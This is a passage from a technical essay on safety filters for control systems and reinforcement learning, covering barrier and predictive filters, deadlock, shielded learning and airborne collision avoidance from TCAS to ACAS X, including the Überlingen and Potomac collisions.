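These filters minimise different things, but none minimises its effect on the task. The least-restrictive filter minimises the set of actions it blocks. A barrier filter minimises how much it changes the current action, subject to a condition that applies well before the system reaches the edge of the safe set. A standard predictive filter also minimises this change, but it intervenes only when it can't find a safe plan that begins with the proposed action.

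The measures can give very different results, as in the car example. Suppose the car starts 80 metres from the obstacle at 20 m/s and its task policy always coasts. The least-restrictive filter does nothing for two seconds, then brakes at 5 m/s² for four seconds. The barrier filter with α = 0.5 starts braking at once, increases the braking to about 3.7 m/s² and then eases off. After seven seconds the car is still creeping forward, a little over a metre from the obstacle. The least-restrictive filter therefore intervenes for less time but brakes harder.

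In *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023) measured a similar trade-off on a small drone. The task policy directed the drone along a path that swung 1.5 metres to either side, while the filter had to keep the drone within 0.75 metres. A standard predictive filter minimises only the correction it is about to make. Theirs minimises the weighted sum of corrections over the next several steps, using a simulation of what the task policy will propose. The table gives averages over five flights of 497 time steps each.

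| Corrections counted over | Number of corrections | Overall size of corrections (m) | Largest correction (m) | Jumpiness of the commands (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 76 | 2.96 | 0.46 | 30.3 |
| 2 steps | 81 | 2.89 | 0.45 | 23.2 |
| 5 steps | 175 | 2.51 | 0.42 | 13.7 |
| 10 steps | 194 | 2.03 | 0.30 | 6.2 |

Looking ten steps ahead instead of one reduced the overall size of the corrections by almost a third, but led to two and a half times as many of them. The ten-step filter therefore intervenes least or most depending on whether we measure the size of the corrections or their number, and an engineer has to decide which matters for the machine. For a drone, many small corrections are probably better than a few violent ones.

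Small corrections now can also lead to larger ones later. Borquez and colleagues simulated a rocket with a filter that made sure it reached its landing pad in time. They varied a decay rate that works like α. The rocket's overall performance improved as the rate rose to about 1, then gradually worsened, because at high rates the corrections came so late that they took a lot of thrust. They acknowledge that filters of this kind may be myopic, since each one adjusts only the present action without regard to its long-term effects. The filter accounts for future safety but not for the effort needed to maintain it.

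Borquez and colleagues also compared filters on a simulated blimp flying among spherical obstacles and on a real wheeled robot. The least-restrictive filter, with the escape policy as its fallback, needed the least computing but produced jerky, energetic movements. Choosing the nearest safe action at the edge, instead of the strongest escape, made the motion smoother. A barrier-style filter kept the blimp further from the obstacles, although a low decay rate sent it on a winding, inefficient route. Both filters that intervened only at the edge let the blimp clip obstacles slightly, because a computer acts in discrete steps. On the robot, starting the intervention at V = 0.05 instead of 0 prevented this. They recommend the barrier-style filter with a high decay rate, which is a reasonable compromise when there is enough computing power to run it.

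### Chatter

The jumpiness in the table comes mostly from *chatter*, which is control switching back and forth between the task policy and the filter. The car with one-second checks also chatters. From 50 metres and 20 m/s, the least-restrictive filter brakes fully for two seconds, which leaves the car 20 metres away at 10 m/s. Coasting is now just acceptable, so the filter releases the brakes for a second. Then it brakes fully again until the car stops. The car is safe throughout, but the on-off braking would be uncomfortable for passengers.

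Chatter can also threaten safety. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues point out that engineers may not have measured how a machine responds to such rapid commands, so the model behind the safety guarantee may be wrong when the filter intervenes most. Near the boundary, their drone swung back and forth by 16.3 centimetres with the one-step filter and 3.6 centimetres with the ten-step filter.

The improvement requires more computation, and in simulation the ten-step problem took about 60% longer to solve than the one-step problem. More importantly, the filter has to simulate the task policy, so it no longer works when that policy is unknown, as with a human pilot. The safety guarantee still holds because it depends on the safe plan, and a bad forecast of the task policy only makes the motion less smooth.

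Engineers can also reduce interventions by designing the task policy to account for the filter. Hsu and colleagues describe work that reduced the number of interventions by adding the safety value to a learning robot's reward. They also describe a driving planner that takes the filter into account and swerves gently before an override becomes necessary. Oh and colleagues argue that a task policy doesn't need explicit knowledge of the filter if it trains with the filter switched on, because overrides that hurt performance then lower its reward. That works when the policy can train in the same conditions in which it will run, but it doesn't help when someone places a finished policy behind a new filter.

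### Unwanted resting points and deadlock

The safety theorem does not guarantee progress, and a machine that stands still forever can satisfy it. Suppose a robot can move in any direction and its task policy always steers straight for a goal, with a round pillar in the way. If the robot, the centre of the pillar and the goal are exactly in line, the robot drives up to the pillar and stops, because the task policy commands it to go straight ahead and the nearest permitted velocity is zero.

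A robot slightly off that line gets past, because the filter removes only the part of its velocity that points into the pillar, and the rest carries it around the side. But if the obstacle has a wide, flat face, the robot slides along the face to the point nearest the goal and stays there. After a small disturbance, it slides back to the same point.

Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, analyse such traps for task policies that would always reach the goal without a filter. They prove that the standard barrier filter adds resting points only on the edge of the safe set. The positions of these points don't depend on the decay rate, so loosening the filter doesn't remove them. For systems with two state variables and a bounded obstacle, they show that the number of unwanted resting points is odd, so there is always at least one. They also give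 an obstacle shape that creates a stable trap for every task policy that would otherwise reach the goal. In other cases, the filtered system can circle forever or drift off without limit.

At least one resting point is unavoidable. Some starting positions lead the robot around the left of the obstacle and others around the right. If its motion changes smoothly with position, there must be positions in between from which it goes neither way. At best, there is a single resting point, and it is unstable, so the slightest nudge will move the robot off it.

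In *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) try to reach that best case. They simulate many runs and adjust the task policy, the decay rate and the filter's weighting of different corrections together, so that more runs end at the goal. In their obstacle-avoidance examples, this removed stable traps while keeping the system safe. The method covers linear systems with linear task policies, which are much simpler than most robots. *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (2026) offers a test for a similarly simple class of systems. The test counts the positive real eigenvalues of the matrix that describes the motion while the filter is active. If the matrix is invertible, the goal is the only resting point exactly when that count is even.

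Adjusting the filter and the task policy together gives up some of the separation that made filters attractive. The safety guarantee still holds for any task policy, but the assurance of reaching the goal holds only for the pair that the engineer tuned, so a team that replaces the task policy has to check for traps again.

Filters on different robots can also block each other, as when two robots meet at a narrow passage and each waits forever for the other to pass. *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (2026) defines deadlock as a state in which every robot is at rest, the filtered commands are all zero and no robot has cleared the conflict area. The paper treats freedom from deadlock as a requirement separate from safety. It counts a pair as safe if at least one robot keeps its braking distance, plus a margin, from the conflict area,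 which leaves the other free to go through. The larger of the two robots' barrier values expresses this condition, but it has a kink where the values are equal and so can't serve as an ordinary barrier function. The paper therefore develops a coupled barrier function for the group.

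## What happens when an agent learns behind a shield?

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a numerical reward after each action and adjusts its policy to collect more reward over time. It starts by acting more or less at random, so it usually finds out that an action is disastrous by taking it. A filter that runs from the start of training blocks these actions, but the agent then never experiences their consequences, which affects what it learns.

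### From written rules to a shield

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) showed how to build such a filter automatically when states and actions are discrete. One example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. Up to 1 litre flows out every second, and 1 to 2 litres flow in each second the inlet valve is open. The agent controls the valve and tries to use as little energy as possible. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear.

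The designer writes these rules in *linear temporal logic*, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. With G for "always" and X for "at the next step", the rule about closing the valve is:

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

If the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it must stay closed for the two steps after that. Software translates the rules into an *automaton*, a network of states in which each new observation and action determines the next state. Breaking any rule leads to an error state. The automaton can store history that can't be read from the water level alone, such as how long ago the valve moved.

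The designer also supplies an *abstraction* of the environment, a coarse model of what can happen next. The tank's abstraction includes how fast the level can change but not energy use, which the agent has to learn about. The software pairs the states of the two models to form a game, which has 602 states for the tank. The environment chooses what the agent observes, and the agent chooses an action. Solving the game means finding every state from which the environment can force an error, much as reachability analysis does. The remaining states are the maximal safe set for the abstraction, and the shield permits an action only if it leads to one of them whatever the environment does.

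The tank's shield stops the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres. Once open, the valve must stay open for three seconds, which could add 6 litres and fill a tank that held 94. When the level is low, the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because 3 litres could drain away while the valve is shut.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield blocks no more than it has to, given the abstraction. For every blocked action, some environment that fits the abstraction would make a violation possible whatever the agent did afterward. But the guarantee no longer holds if the real environment does something the abstraction excludes. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) gives the same warning for agents that can't observe their whole state.

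In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) built shields for agents that can observe only part of their environment's state. Their shield tracks every state the agent might be in and permits an action only if it is safe in all of them. The designer has to know which changes of state are possible, but not how likely they are.

### A list of safe actions or a correction

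A shield can act before the agent chooses, by giving it a list of safe actions, or afterward, by replacing the chosen action if it is unsafe. The second kind also works with an agent that has finished learning and has no information about the shield.

When a shield replaces an unsafe action, the agent learns which action was carried out and what reward it earned. The designer still has to decide what reward to record for the action the agent proposed. The designer can penalize that action, which discourages the agent from proposing it again, or give it the same reward as the replacement, which leaves the agent no reason to stop proposing unsafe actions. Even a penalty doesn't guarantee that the trained agent will never propose an unsafe action, so Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that a correcting shield must stay on after training in either case.

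The experiments tested shields on the tank, two grid worlds, a simulated car and *Seaquest*, an Atari submarine game. For the tank, grid and car tasks, computing the shields took two seconds or less, and shielded agents learned faster than unshielded ones. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. In *Seaquest*, the shield prevented violations without changing the agent's score.

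In the smaller grid world, the robot could stay on a bomb for at most two steps. In the larger one, another robot circled the centre, and the agent found the best route only when it could submit a ranked list of three actions and was not penalised when the shield corrected it. The shield carried out the first safe action on the list, and the agent could learn from several proposals at once. Agents that were penalised, or could submit only one action, settled on worse routes.

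### Shields that tolerate a stated risk

Shields of this kind block any action that might make failure unavoidable, however small the chance. In Carr and colleagues' game *Evade*, an agent has to reach a door while a faster robot chases it. The shield blocks some moves that are very unlikely to lead to a collision, and an agent with the shield performs barely better than one without it.

A *probabilistic shield* allows such moves if the risk stays within a limit. Hsu and colleagues express the requirement as:

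P(the system never enters the failure set) ≥ 1 − δ

Here δ is the risk the designer accepts. If δ is zero, the requirement is the same as the worst-case one, as long as the assumed probabilities cover every possible disturbance. A positive δ gives the agent more freedom, but the designer needs to know how likely disturbances are, and failures can happen even if the model is perfect. Hsu and colleagues consider this approach acceptable for a robot vacuum cleaner but not for a self-driving car, where a statistical assessment can miss rare and extreme events.

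The period that δ covers matters as much as its size. Some designs limit the risk at each step instead of over the whole run. If an agent takes an independent 1 in 10,000 risk at every step, it has about a 63% chance of failing within 10,000 steps.

### Does a shield spoil learning?

Shields can interfere with some learning algorithms. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) finds that filters that replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one generally disrupt Q-learning, a common method that estimates the long-term reward of each action. It also finds that a simple change to Q-learning solves the problem.

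A filter can hide information from the learner. At 50 metres from the obstacle and 20 m/s, the car must brake at no less than about 2.4 m/s² for the next second. If the agent proposes to coast, or to brake at 1 or 2 m/s², the filter applies 2.4 m/s² each time, so all three proposals earn the same reward. If the best action is to brake at 3 m/s², the agent can't tell from these rewards that 2 is a better guess than 0. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this *action aliasing* in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*.

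The filter's effect on learning depends on whether the engineer makes it part of the environment or part of the policy. If it is part of the environment, the agent has to learn the filter's effects from experience. If it is part of the policy, the learning algorithm calculates how changing the proposed action would change the executed one. In the car example, this calculated effect is zero, which gives the algorithm no signal for adjusting the proposal. When the filter is part of the environment, the agent estimates the rewards instead, and errors in its estimates can still push the proposal in a useful direction.

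Markgraf and colleagues compared the arrangements in simulations of a pendulum, a small drone, a navigation task and a building's energy system. With an algorithm whose policy always picks the same action in a given state, putting the filter in the environment worked clearly better on every task except the pendulum, where the results were similar. Several runs with the filter in the policy never converged. Penalising the agent according to the size of each correction largely fixed this. With the better of two penalty methods for each task, agents with the filter in the policy matched or beat those with it in the environment, but took 3 to 12 times as long to train.

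Penalties can also reduce performance, as they did slightly for an agent with a randomised policy in the navigation task, where the best route runs close to the obstacles. Penalised agents also settled on worse routes in Alshiekh and colleagues' larger grid world.

These problems are consistent with the proof by Oh and colleagues that a perfect filter does not reduce final performance. Markgraf and colleagues likewise prove that the best achievable reward is the same in both arrangements. Both proofs show that the best safe behaviour is still available, but a particular algorithm may not find it. Oh and colleagues also assume bounded rewards, and they don't say how long learning takes.

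A shield can make learning much faster. In one of Carr and colleagues' mazes, an unshielded agent that moves at random hits a trap after about 12 steps, which ends the attempt. With a shield, it survives and reaches the exit after about 47 steps on average, so it finds the reward early in training. In experiments by Oh and colleagues, a robot that had to circle quickly inside a walled square learned in substantially fewer steps with a collision-free filter than without a filter. The gain was smaller when the robot only had to drive to a goal, probably because the direct route was often safe. The objection therefore applies to particular algorithms and poorly chosen penalties, not to shields in general.

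### Learning the filter along with the policy

All these shields need a model or a simulator before training starts. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) try to use only a definition of failure and some initial data. Their method, Dyna-SAuR, trains several neural networks to predict what the machine will do next. The predictions are unreliable where the networks disagree, so the method treats those situations as failures too.

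It then repeats a cycle:

- It trains a filter, inside the learned model, to avoid both real failures and situations where the predictions are unreliable.
- It trains the task policy behind that filter, partly in the model and partly on the machine.
- It adds the new data from the machine to the model, which becomes reliable in more situations, so the next filter can be less restrictive.

Eisele and colleagues tested this in simulation on a cart that balances a pole while moving to a goal, and on a two-legged walker with 17 state variables. The cart failed at most once in each of ten training runs. On both tasks, Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures than the methods they compared it with. It earned more reward than the other safety methods on the cart and about as much as the best of them on the walker. A similar method with no safety measures earned more reward than Dyna-SAuR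 on both tasks.

These failure counts are impressive for a filter that starts with so little knowledge, but they exclude any failures during the initial data collection. The filter also lacks a guarantee like the one Hsu and colleagues proved, which holds for every task policy. Dyna-SAuR trains the filter against a mixture of random behaviour and the latest task policy with random variations, and allows a small probability of failure over a limited horizon. A new policy might take actions that the filter handles badly, although retraining in every cycle reduces that risk. On the walker, performance stopped improving early, and Eisele and colleagues suggest that their method doesn't yet explore complicated systems efficiently.

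### What happens when the shield is removed?

An agent that behaves safely behind a shield may have learned to avoid danger, or it may depend on the shield. Carr and colleagues tested this by removing the shield partway through training. They used six small grid worlds and trained each agent for 5,000 episodes, with at most one violation possible per episode. Some agents lost the shield abruptly after 1,000 episodes. For others, the probability that the shield would act at each step fell gradually from 1 to 0. The table gives the average number of violations for one learning algorithm.

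| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed abruptly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

The agents whose shield was suddenly removed broke the rules in almost half of the remaining 4,000 episodes. They had learned useful routes but little about danger. This shield gave them a list of safe actions to choose from, so they had never tried an unsafe one or been penalized for it.

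Removing the shield gradually worked far better. The agent occasionally took an unsafe action and received the penalty, while the shield still prevented most other mistakes. An agent can therefore largely internalise a constraint, but in this experiment it had to break the rule a few times first. Such violations are tolerable in a grid world, but not where a single failure would be catastrophic. There were also still five violations after training, and *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* notes that an agent that keeps exploring after training may still act unsafely.

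Many engineers avoid the problem by never removing the filter. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano et al., 2024) contrasts its approach with methods that try to phase the filter out, and evaluates only how well the policy and filter perform together. This is sensible when the filter is reliable, but good results are weak evidence of how the policy would perform on its own. If the filter fails or someone disables it, the machine could be running a policy that has never had to avoid danger.

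### Policies that take the filter into account

A policy can also use information about its filter to avoid triggering it. The learning robot of Akametalu and colleagues and the driving planner of Leung and colleagues, both described earlier, do this. Hsu and colleagues add that fewer interventions helped the robot learn. Hu and colleagues extended the idea to more kinds of filter, and later combined it with driving that reduces uncertainty about what other people intend to do.

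Fewer interventions show that the policy and the filter work well together, but the policy may still be unsafe alone, because it may rely on the filter in rare situations that hardly affect the average. Carr and colleagues' experiment is the most direct evidence on whether a policy is safe without its filter, but it didn't involve policies of this kind.

Penalizing an agent for future corrections as well as the current one gives it a reason to plan ahead to avoid being overridden. Markgraf and colleagues compare this penalty with one that counts only the current correction, which moves the agent's proposals only as far as the edge of the permitted set. The penalty that includes future corrections can move them well inside, and it did better on three of the four tasks. In these simulations, the agent can't alter the filter or its measurements, so the only way to avoid corrections is to choose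 safer actions.

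## What has airborne collision avoidance shown, from TCAS to ACAS X?

Airliners have carried a safety filter since 1990. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) detects other aircraft on a collision course and advises the pilots to climb or descend. Unlike the fully automatic overrides on some other aircraft, it can't move the controls. The computer serves as the monitor, but the pilot has to fly the fallback maneuver, so a pilot who hesitates or disagrees can defeat the filter.

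The US aviation regulator, the FAA, traces the idea of airborne collision avoidance to 1956, when two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon. Airlines and regulators wanted a last resort for when air traffic control failed to keep aircraft apart. By the early 1970s manufacturers had devices that worked in staged encounters, but the FAA and the airlines concluded that the devices would raise too many unnecessary alarms around busy airports and that crews would stop trusting them. The need to limit unnecessary alarms has shaped the design of these systems ever since.

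### How TCAS detects a threat

Most aircraft carry a *transponder*, a radio that replies automatically when a radar interrogates it. TCAS sends its own interrogations to nearby aircraft, about once a second when they are close. The delay before each reply gives the distance, a directional antenna gives the bearing, and the reply usually contains the other aircraft's altitude. TCAS can't detect an aircraft that has no working transponder.

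The main test uses time instead of distance:

time to closest approach ≈ distance / closing speed

Two aircraft 7.1 nautical miles apart and closing at 710 knots would meet in about 36 seconds. TCAS calculates this time and the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude, and normally alerts only if both are short. This test fails when one aircraft slowly overtakes another, because the time to meet can stay long even when the aircraft are very close together. TCAS therefore also uses fixed minimum distances.

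There are two levels of alert. A *traffic advisory* tells the crew to look for the other aircraft and get ready. A *resolution advisory* tells them what to do. The thresholds depend on altitude, and the table gives some of them.

| Altitude | Traffic advisory | Resolution advisory |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1,000 ft above ground | 20 s | None |
| 1,000 to 2,350 ft above ground | 25 s | 15 s |
| 5,000 to 10,000 ft | 40 s | 25 s |
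| Above 20,000 ft | 48 s | 35 s |

The 35 seconds serve the same purpose as the car's braking distance. TCAS assumes that a pilot takes five seconds to react, then pulls up or pushes down at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity until the aircraft is climbing or descending at 1,500 feet per minute. In 35 seconds that moves the aircraft about 710 feet, more than the 600-foot vertical gap TCAS aims for at most cruising altitudes. But this is a rule of thumb rather than a computed safe set. It extrapolates the other aircraft's present path, and it fails if that aircraft turns or climbs unexpectedly, or if the pilot is slow.

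### Choosing an escape and agreeing on it

To choose a resolution advisory, TCAS simulates a climb and a descent and compares the vertical gap each would leave at the closest approach. It avoids sending an aircraft through the other's altitude if another option gives enough separation. It then generally picks the mildest sufficient advisory, which might be only an instruction not to climb.

If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units also have to choose opposite directions. The first to detect the threat picks a direction and sends a message that restricts the other to the opposite one. Occasionally both pick the same direction at the same moment, and the unit whose transponder has the higher identification number then reverses its choice. Such an arbitrary rule is enough to prevent the standoff of two robots at a narrow passage, as long as both follow it.

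The FAA's safety studies found that TCAS reduces an aircraft's near midair collisions by more than 90%, although it also causes a few that would not otherwise have happened. The size of the reduction depends on pilots responding roughly as the system's designers assumed.

### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft was flying north from Bergamo to Brussels, and a Tupolev 154 was flying west from Moscow to Barcelona. Both were at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany, under air traffic control from Zurich. The BFU, Germany's accident investigation agency, reconstructed what followed in its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

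One controller was working alone at two workstations while his colleague rested, a practice that management had tolerated for years. Technicians were upgrading the radar system, and their work had disabled the visual conflict warning and the direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres. The controller was busy with a delayed Airbus and a faulty backup telephone. His instruction for the Tupolev to descend came a minute after 21:33:49 UTC, the deadline for keeping the required separation.

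| Time (UTC) | Seconds to collision | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | 50 | Both crews receive a traffic advisory. |
| 21:34:49 | 43 | The controller begins telling the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet. |
| 21:34:56 | 36 | His message ends and the Tupolev's pilot pushes the nose down. At the same moment, TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. |
| 21:34:58 | 34 | The Boeing's captain has switched off the autopilot and is starting to descend. |
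| 21:34:59 | 33 | The Tupolev's copilot points out the advisory to climb. The instructor in command replies that the controller is guiding them down. |
| 21:35:03 | 29 | The controller repeats his instruction, and the Tupolev's crew acknowledges it. |
| 21:35:10 | 22 | TCAS advises the Boeing to descend faster, and it does. |
| 21:35:19 | 13 | The Boeing's crew reports a "TCAS descent". The controller is dealing with the Airbus and doesn't hear it. |
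| 21:35:24 | 8 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb faster. The copilot points this out too. |
| 21:35:32 | 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. |

All 71 people on board died, 69 of them on the Tupolev.

Either instruction alone would probably have prevented the collision. The Tupolev was about 1,100 feet below its original altitude when the paths crossed, so it would have passed under a Boeing that stayed level. If the Tupolev had followed its TCAS instruction to climb, the two aircraft would have moved apart. They collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS.

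The BFU judged that the Boeing's crew responded correctly. The Tupolev's crew had to choose between the controller's instruction and TCAS, and the written rules offered little guidance. Their flight manual described air traffic control as the most important means of avoiding collisions and TCAS as an additional instrument, but also prohibited manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS advisory. The international rules let pilots use their "best judgement and full authority". The crew had studied TCAS in a classroom and in a cockpit on the ground, but had never practised with it in a simulator. The BFU believes they would have obeyed TCAS if the controller hadn't already told them to descend.

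TCAS had no information about the controller's instructions to the Tupolev. The controller's screen didn't show TCAS advisories, because nobody had yet activated the automatic link that could send them to the ground. He could learn of an advisory only by radio, and the Boeing's crew couldn't report theirs at first because the controller and the Tupolev were using the frequency.

TCAS could have prevented the collision by reversing both advisories, so that the Boeing climbed while the Tupolev continued down. The installed software, version 7, could issue a reversal only if at least nine seconds had passed since the first advisory and at least four remained. The aircraft also had to be more than 100 feet apart already in the new direction, and the predicted gap had to be larger with the reversal than with the original advisory. Both aircraft were descending at similar rates and were less than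 100 feet apart in altitude, so TCAS never reversed the advisories. Its designers had added the conditions to stop advisories from switching back and forth, which would have made pilots trust them less.

### A near miss in Japan, and what changed

In January 2001, 17 months before Überlingen, two Japan Airlines jets nearly collided after a controller told one to descend. Its TCAS advised a climb, but the crew kept descending. The FAA cites both events as the reason for changing the reversal software, and notes that in both cases pilots flew opposite to the advisory.

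Under FAA guidance, pilots should now follow a TCAS resolution advisory even if it contradicts a controller, and should never manoeuvre against the advisory. They may decline to follow it if following it would endanger the flight, or if they have definitely seen the other aircraft and can keep clear of it. Once a crew reports that it is responding to an advisory, the controller must not give contrary instructions and is not responsible for separating that aircraft from others until the encounter is over. Ground proximity warnings take priority over TCAS advisories. A crew with 30 seconds left can't work out which instruction is based on better information, so a fixed order of priority is worth having even if it is occasionally wrong.

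Version 7.1 of the software detects situations like the one at Überlingen, in which two aircraft at nearly the same altitude climb or descend together because one isn't following its advisory. It can then reverse the advisories. Pilots don't have to learn anything new to benefit, according to *TCAS II version 7.1*. The change took a long time to arrive, though. The technical standard dates from June 2008, and in 2011 the FAA expected older versions to stay in use for the foreseeable future.

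Version 7.1 also replaced an ambiguous phrase. Some advisories used the phrase "adjust vertical speed", which always meant to climb or descend more slowly, but some pilots did the opposite. The new advisory is "level off", even where a smaller change would have been enough. A designer trying only to minimize the size of the correction would have kept the old advisory, but pilots are less likely to misunderstand the new one.

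### The cost of needless alerts

Pilots also ignore advisories they consider unreasonable. An earlier version of TCAS sometimes told a descending crew to climb because another aircraft was climbing towards them, although both aircraft were about to level off at different altitudes. The FAA found that pilots did not follow most of these advisories, and controllers found it disruptive when pilots did follow them. Version 7 first tells both crews to limit their vertical speed, and issues a stronger advisory only if that fails.

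FAA's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) Overview* (2014) concludes that TCAS works as intended but still alerts during many normal, safe flights. In MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Can AI replace air traffic controllers* (2025), James Kuchar, who helps lead air traffic research there, calls TCAS "extremely successful but also very rigid". He adds that aircraft now fly close together more often than when engineers designed it in the 1980s.

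Each correction to TCAS has added special cases to a set of hand-written rules. The resulting logic is hard to modify and hard to adapt to new kinds of sensor, according to *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System for Safe, Suitable, and Acceptable* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013). For ACAS X, the intended replacement for TCAS, engineers specify how aircraft and pilots are likely to behave and how bad each outcome would be, and a computer derives the rules.

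### How ACAS X chooses an advisory

*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) identifies two kinds of uncertainty that the design has to handle. Sensors give noisy measurements of aircraft positions, and pilots vary in how they respond, so nobody can predict exactly where the aircraft will go.

In a simplified version, the state consists of the altitude difference between the aircraft, their vertical speeds, the time to closest approach and the advisory already in force. The model gives the probability of each state that could follow one second later, allowing for the chance that the pilot hasn't reacted yet. A near collision carries a very large penalty, while issuing an alert or changing one that the crew is already following carries a small one.

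*Dynamic programming* then works backward from the closest approach, much as reachability analysis works backward from failure. If C_k(s) is the lowest expected cost from state s with k seconds left, then:

C_k(s) = min over a of { c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) C_{k−1}(s′) }

Here a is an advisory (or no advisory), c(s, a) is its immediate cost, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′. The sum covers every possible next state. At k = 0, the cost is the collision cost if the aircraft are too close and zero otherwise. The computer does this calculation once, before any flight, and stores the results in a table. Researchers have since used neural networks to compress such tables.

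During flight, ACAS X estimates the relative position and speed of nearby aircraft, compares the costs of the pilot's possible actions and selects one, according to MGHPCC, a Massachusetts computing centre. Because the estimate is uncertain, the system can average the table's costs over the states the aircraft might be in.

An example with invented numbers shows why it may be better to delay an alert. Suppose the system assigns a penalty of 1 to any alert and 10,000 to a collision. Another aircraft is climbing towards yours and has a 90% chance of levelling off in the next five seconds. If the system alerts now, the remaining risk of collision is 1 in 100,000, so the expected penalty is 1 + 0.1 = 1.1. If it waits, there is a 10% chance that it will have to alert later, when the risk will be 1 in 5,000. The expected penalty is then 0.1 × (1 + 2) = 0.3, so waiting is better. If the risk after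 a late alert were 1 in 500, the expected penalty for waiting would be 0.1 × (1 + 20) = 2.1, and the system should alert at once.

A worst-case analysis can't distinguish these choices, because a collision is possible after all of them. The reachability equation takes the minimum over disturbances, while this equation takes an average. The difference is decisive when a human pilot has to carry out the advisories, because in the worst case the pilot ignores them all and no advisory helps. An engineer could exclude such pilots from the analysis, but then the guarantee would not cover the Tupolev's crew.

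Like a probabilistic shield, ACAS X accepts some risk in exchange for fewer interventions and relies on its designers' estimates, in this case of how often pilots respond late or aircraft level off. The designers balance risk against interventions through the penalties they choose. This trade seems reasonable, because TCAS makes the same one through its time thresholds, where it is harder to see and adjust. But ACAS X gives up the worst-case guarantee.

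MGHPCC's *ACAS X* reports billions of simulated flight hours and far fewer nuisance alerts. ACAS X has versions for airliners (Xa), large drones (Xu), small drones (sXu) and helicopters (Xr). Adoption has been slow. Lincoln Laboratory was still testing ACAS X in July 2025, 13 years after Kochenderfer and colleagues described the design, and the helicopter version was still under development in January 2026. An accident investigation provides the clearest measurement of how much ACAS X could reduce collision risk.

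### The Washington collision and the limits of altitude

On 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a PSA Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents, found systemic failures by the FAA and the Army in airspace design, safety oversight and risk management (*Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, 2026).

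The jet had been approaching runway 1 when the tower asked its crew to use runway 33 instead. The helicopter was following a published route along the river at low altitude. The NTSB (2026) told Congress that the tower had combined the controller positions for helicopters and other local traffic. AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report* says a blocked radio transmission kept the helicopter's crew from hearing part of an instruction to pass behind the jet. The helicopter's crew believed they had the traffic in sight, and were flying above the route's published altitude.

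The jet's TCAS worked as designed, but it issued no resolution advisory because the aircraft was too low. TCAS switches off its alerts in stages as an aircraft descends:

- Below 1,450 feet above the ground, it no longer advises a faster descent.
- Below 1,100 feet, it no longer advises any descent.
- Below about 1,000 feet, it issues no resolution advisories at all.
- Below about 500 feet, it also stops its spoken alerts.

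These limits are reasonable because an aircraft about to land has little room to descend, and other traffic is often close by. An earlier update to TCAS was mainly meant to reduce nuisance alerts at low altitude and when aircraft were levelling off. But the limits also mean TCAS gives the least protection where aircraft routinely fly closest together. The low accident rate with TCAS at cruising altitude is therefore not evidence that it would prevent a collision on final approach.

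Niles reports in *NTSB Final Report on DCA Collision Drops* that the jet's crew had about one second to react and that ACAS Xr would have given them about eight. Xr is the helicopter version, so the figure is only a rough guide to what newer equipment could do for an airliner. TCAS allows five seconds for a pilot's first reaction, which would have left three seconds to move the aircraft, enough for about 36 feet at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity. That might have been enough to avoid this collision, since the helicopter's rotor struck the end of the jet's left wing, but it leaves almost no margin.

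Investigators simulated the helicopter with a developmental version of ACAS Xr, leaving the jet's TCAS and the altitude limits unchanged. The risk of a near midair collision fell by more than half, according to the NTSB's *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (2026). The real helicopter had no integrated traffic alert system, but in the simulation the helicopter crew could also receive a warning and act on it. NTSB staff proposed recommendations on ACAS Xr to the FAA and to RTCA, which writes the technical standards. They also proposed one on alerts that describe where the traffic is, such as "two o'clock, high, two miles", which ACAS does not provide.

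FLYING's *NTSB Issues Recommendations After Fatal D.C. Collision* puts ADS-B In, equipment that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast, at the top of the NTSB's final list. The helicopter's transmitter was not working that night, Niles reports, so a receiver on the jet would have had no broadcast from the helicopter to pick up.

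## What happens when the override acts without a human?

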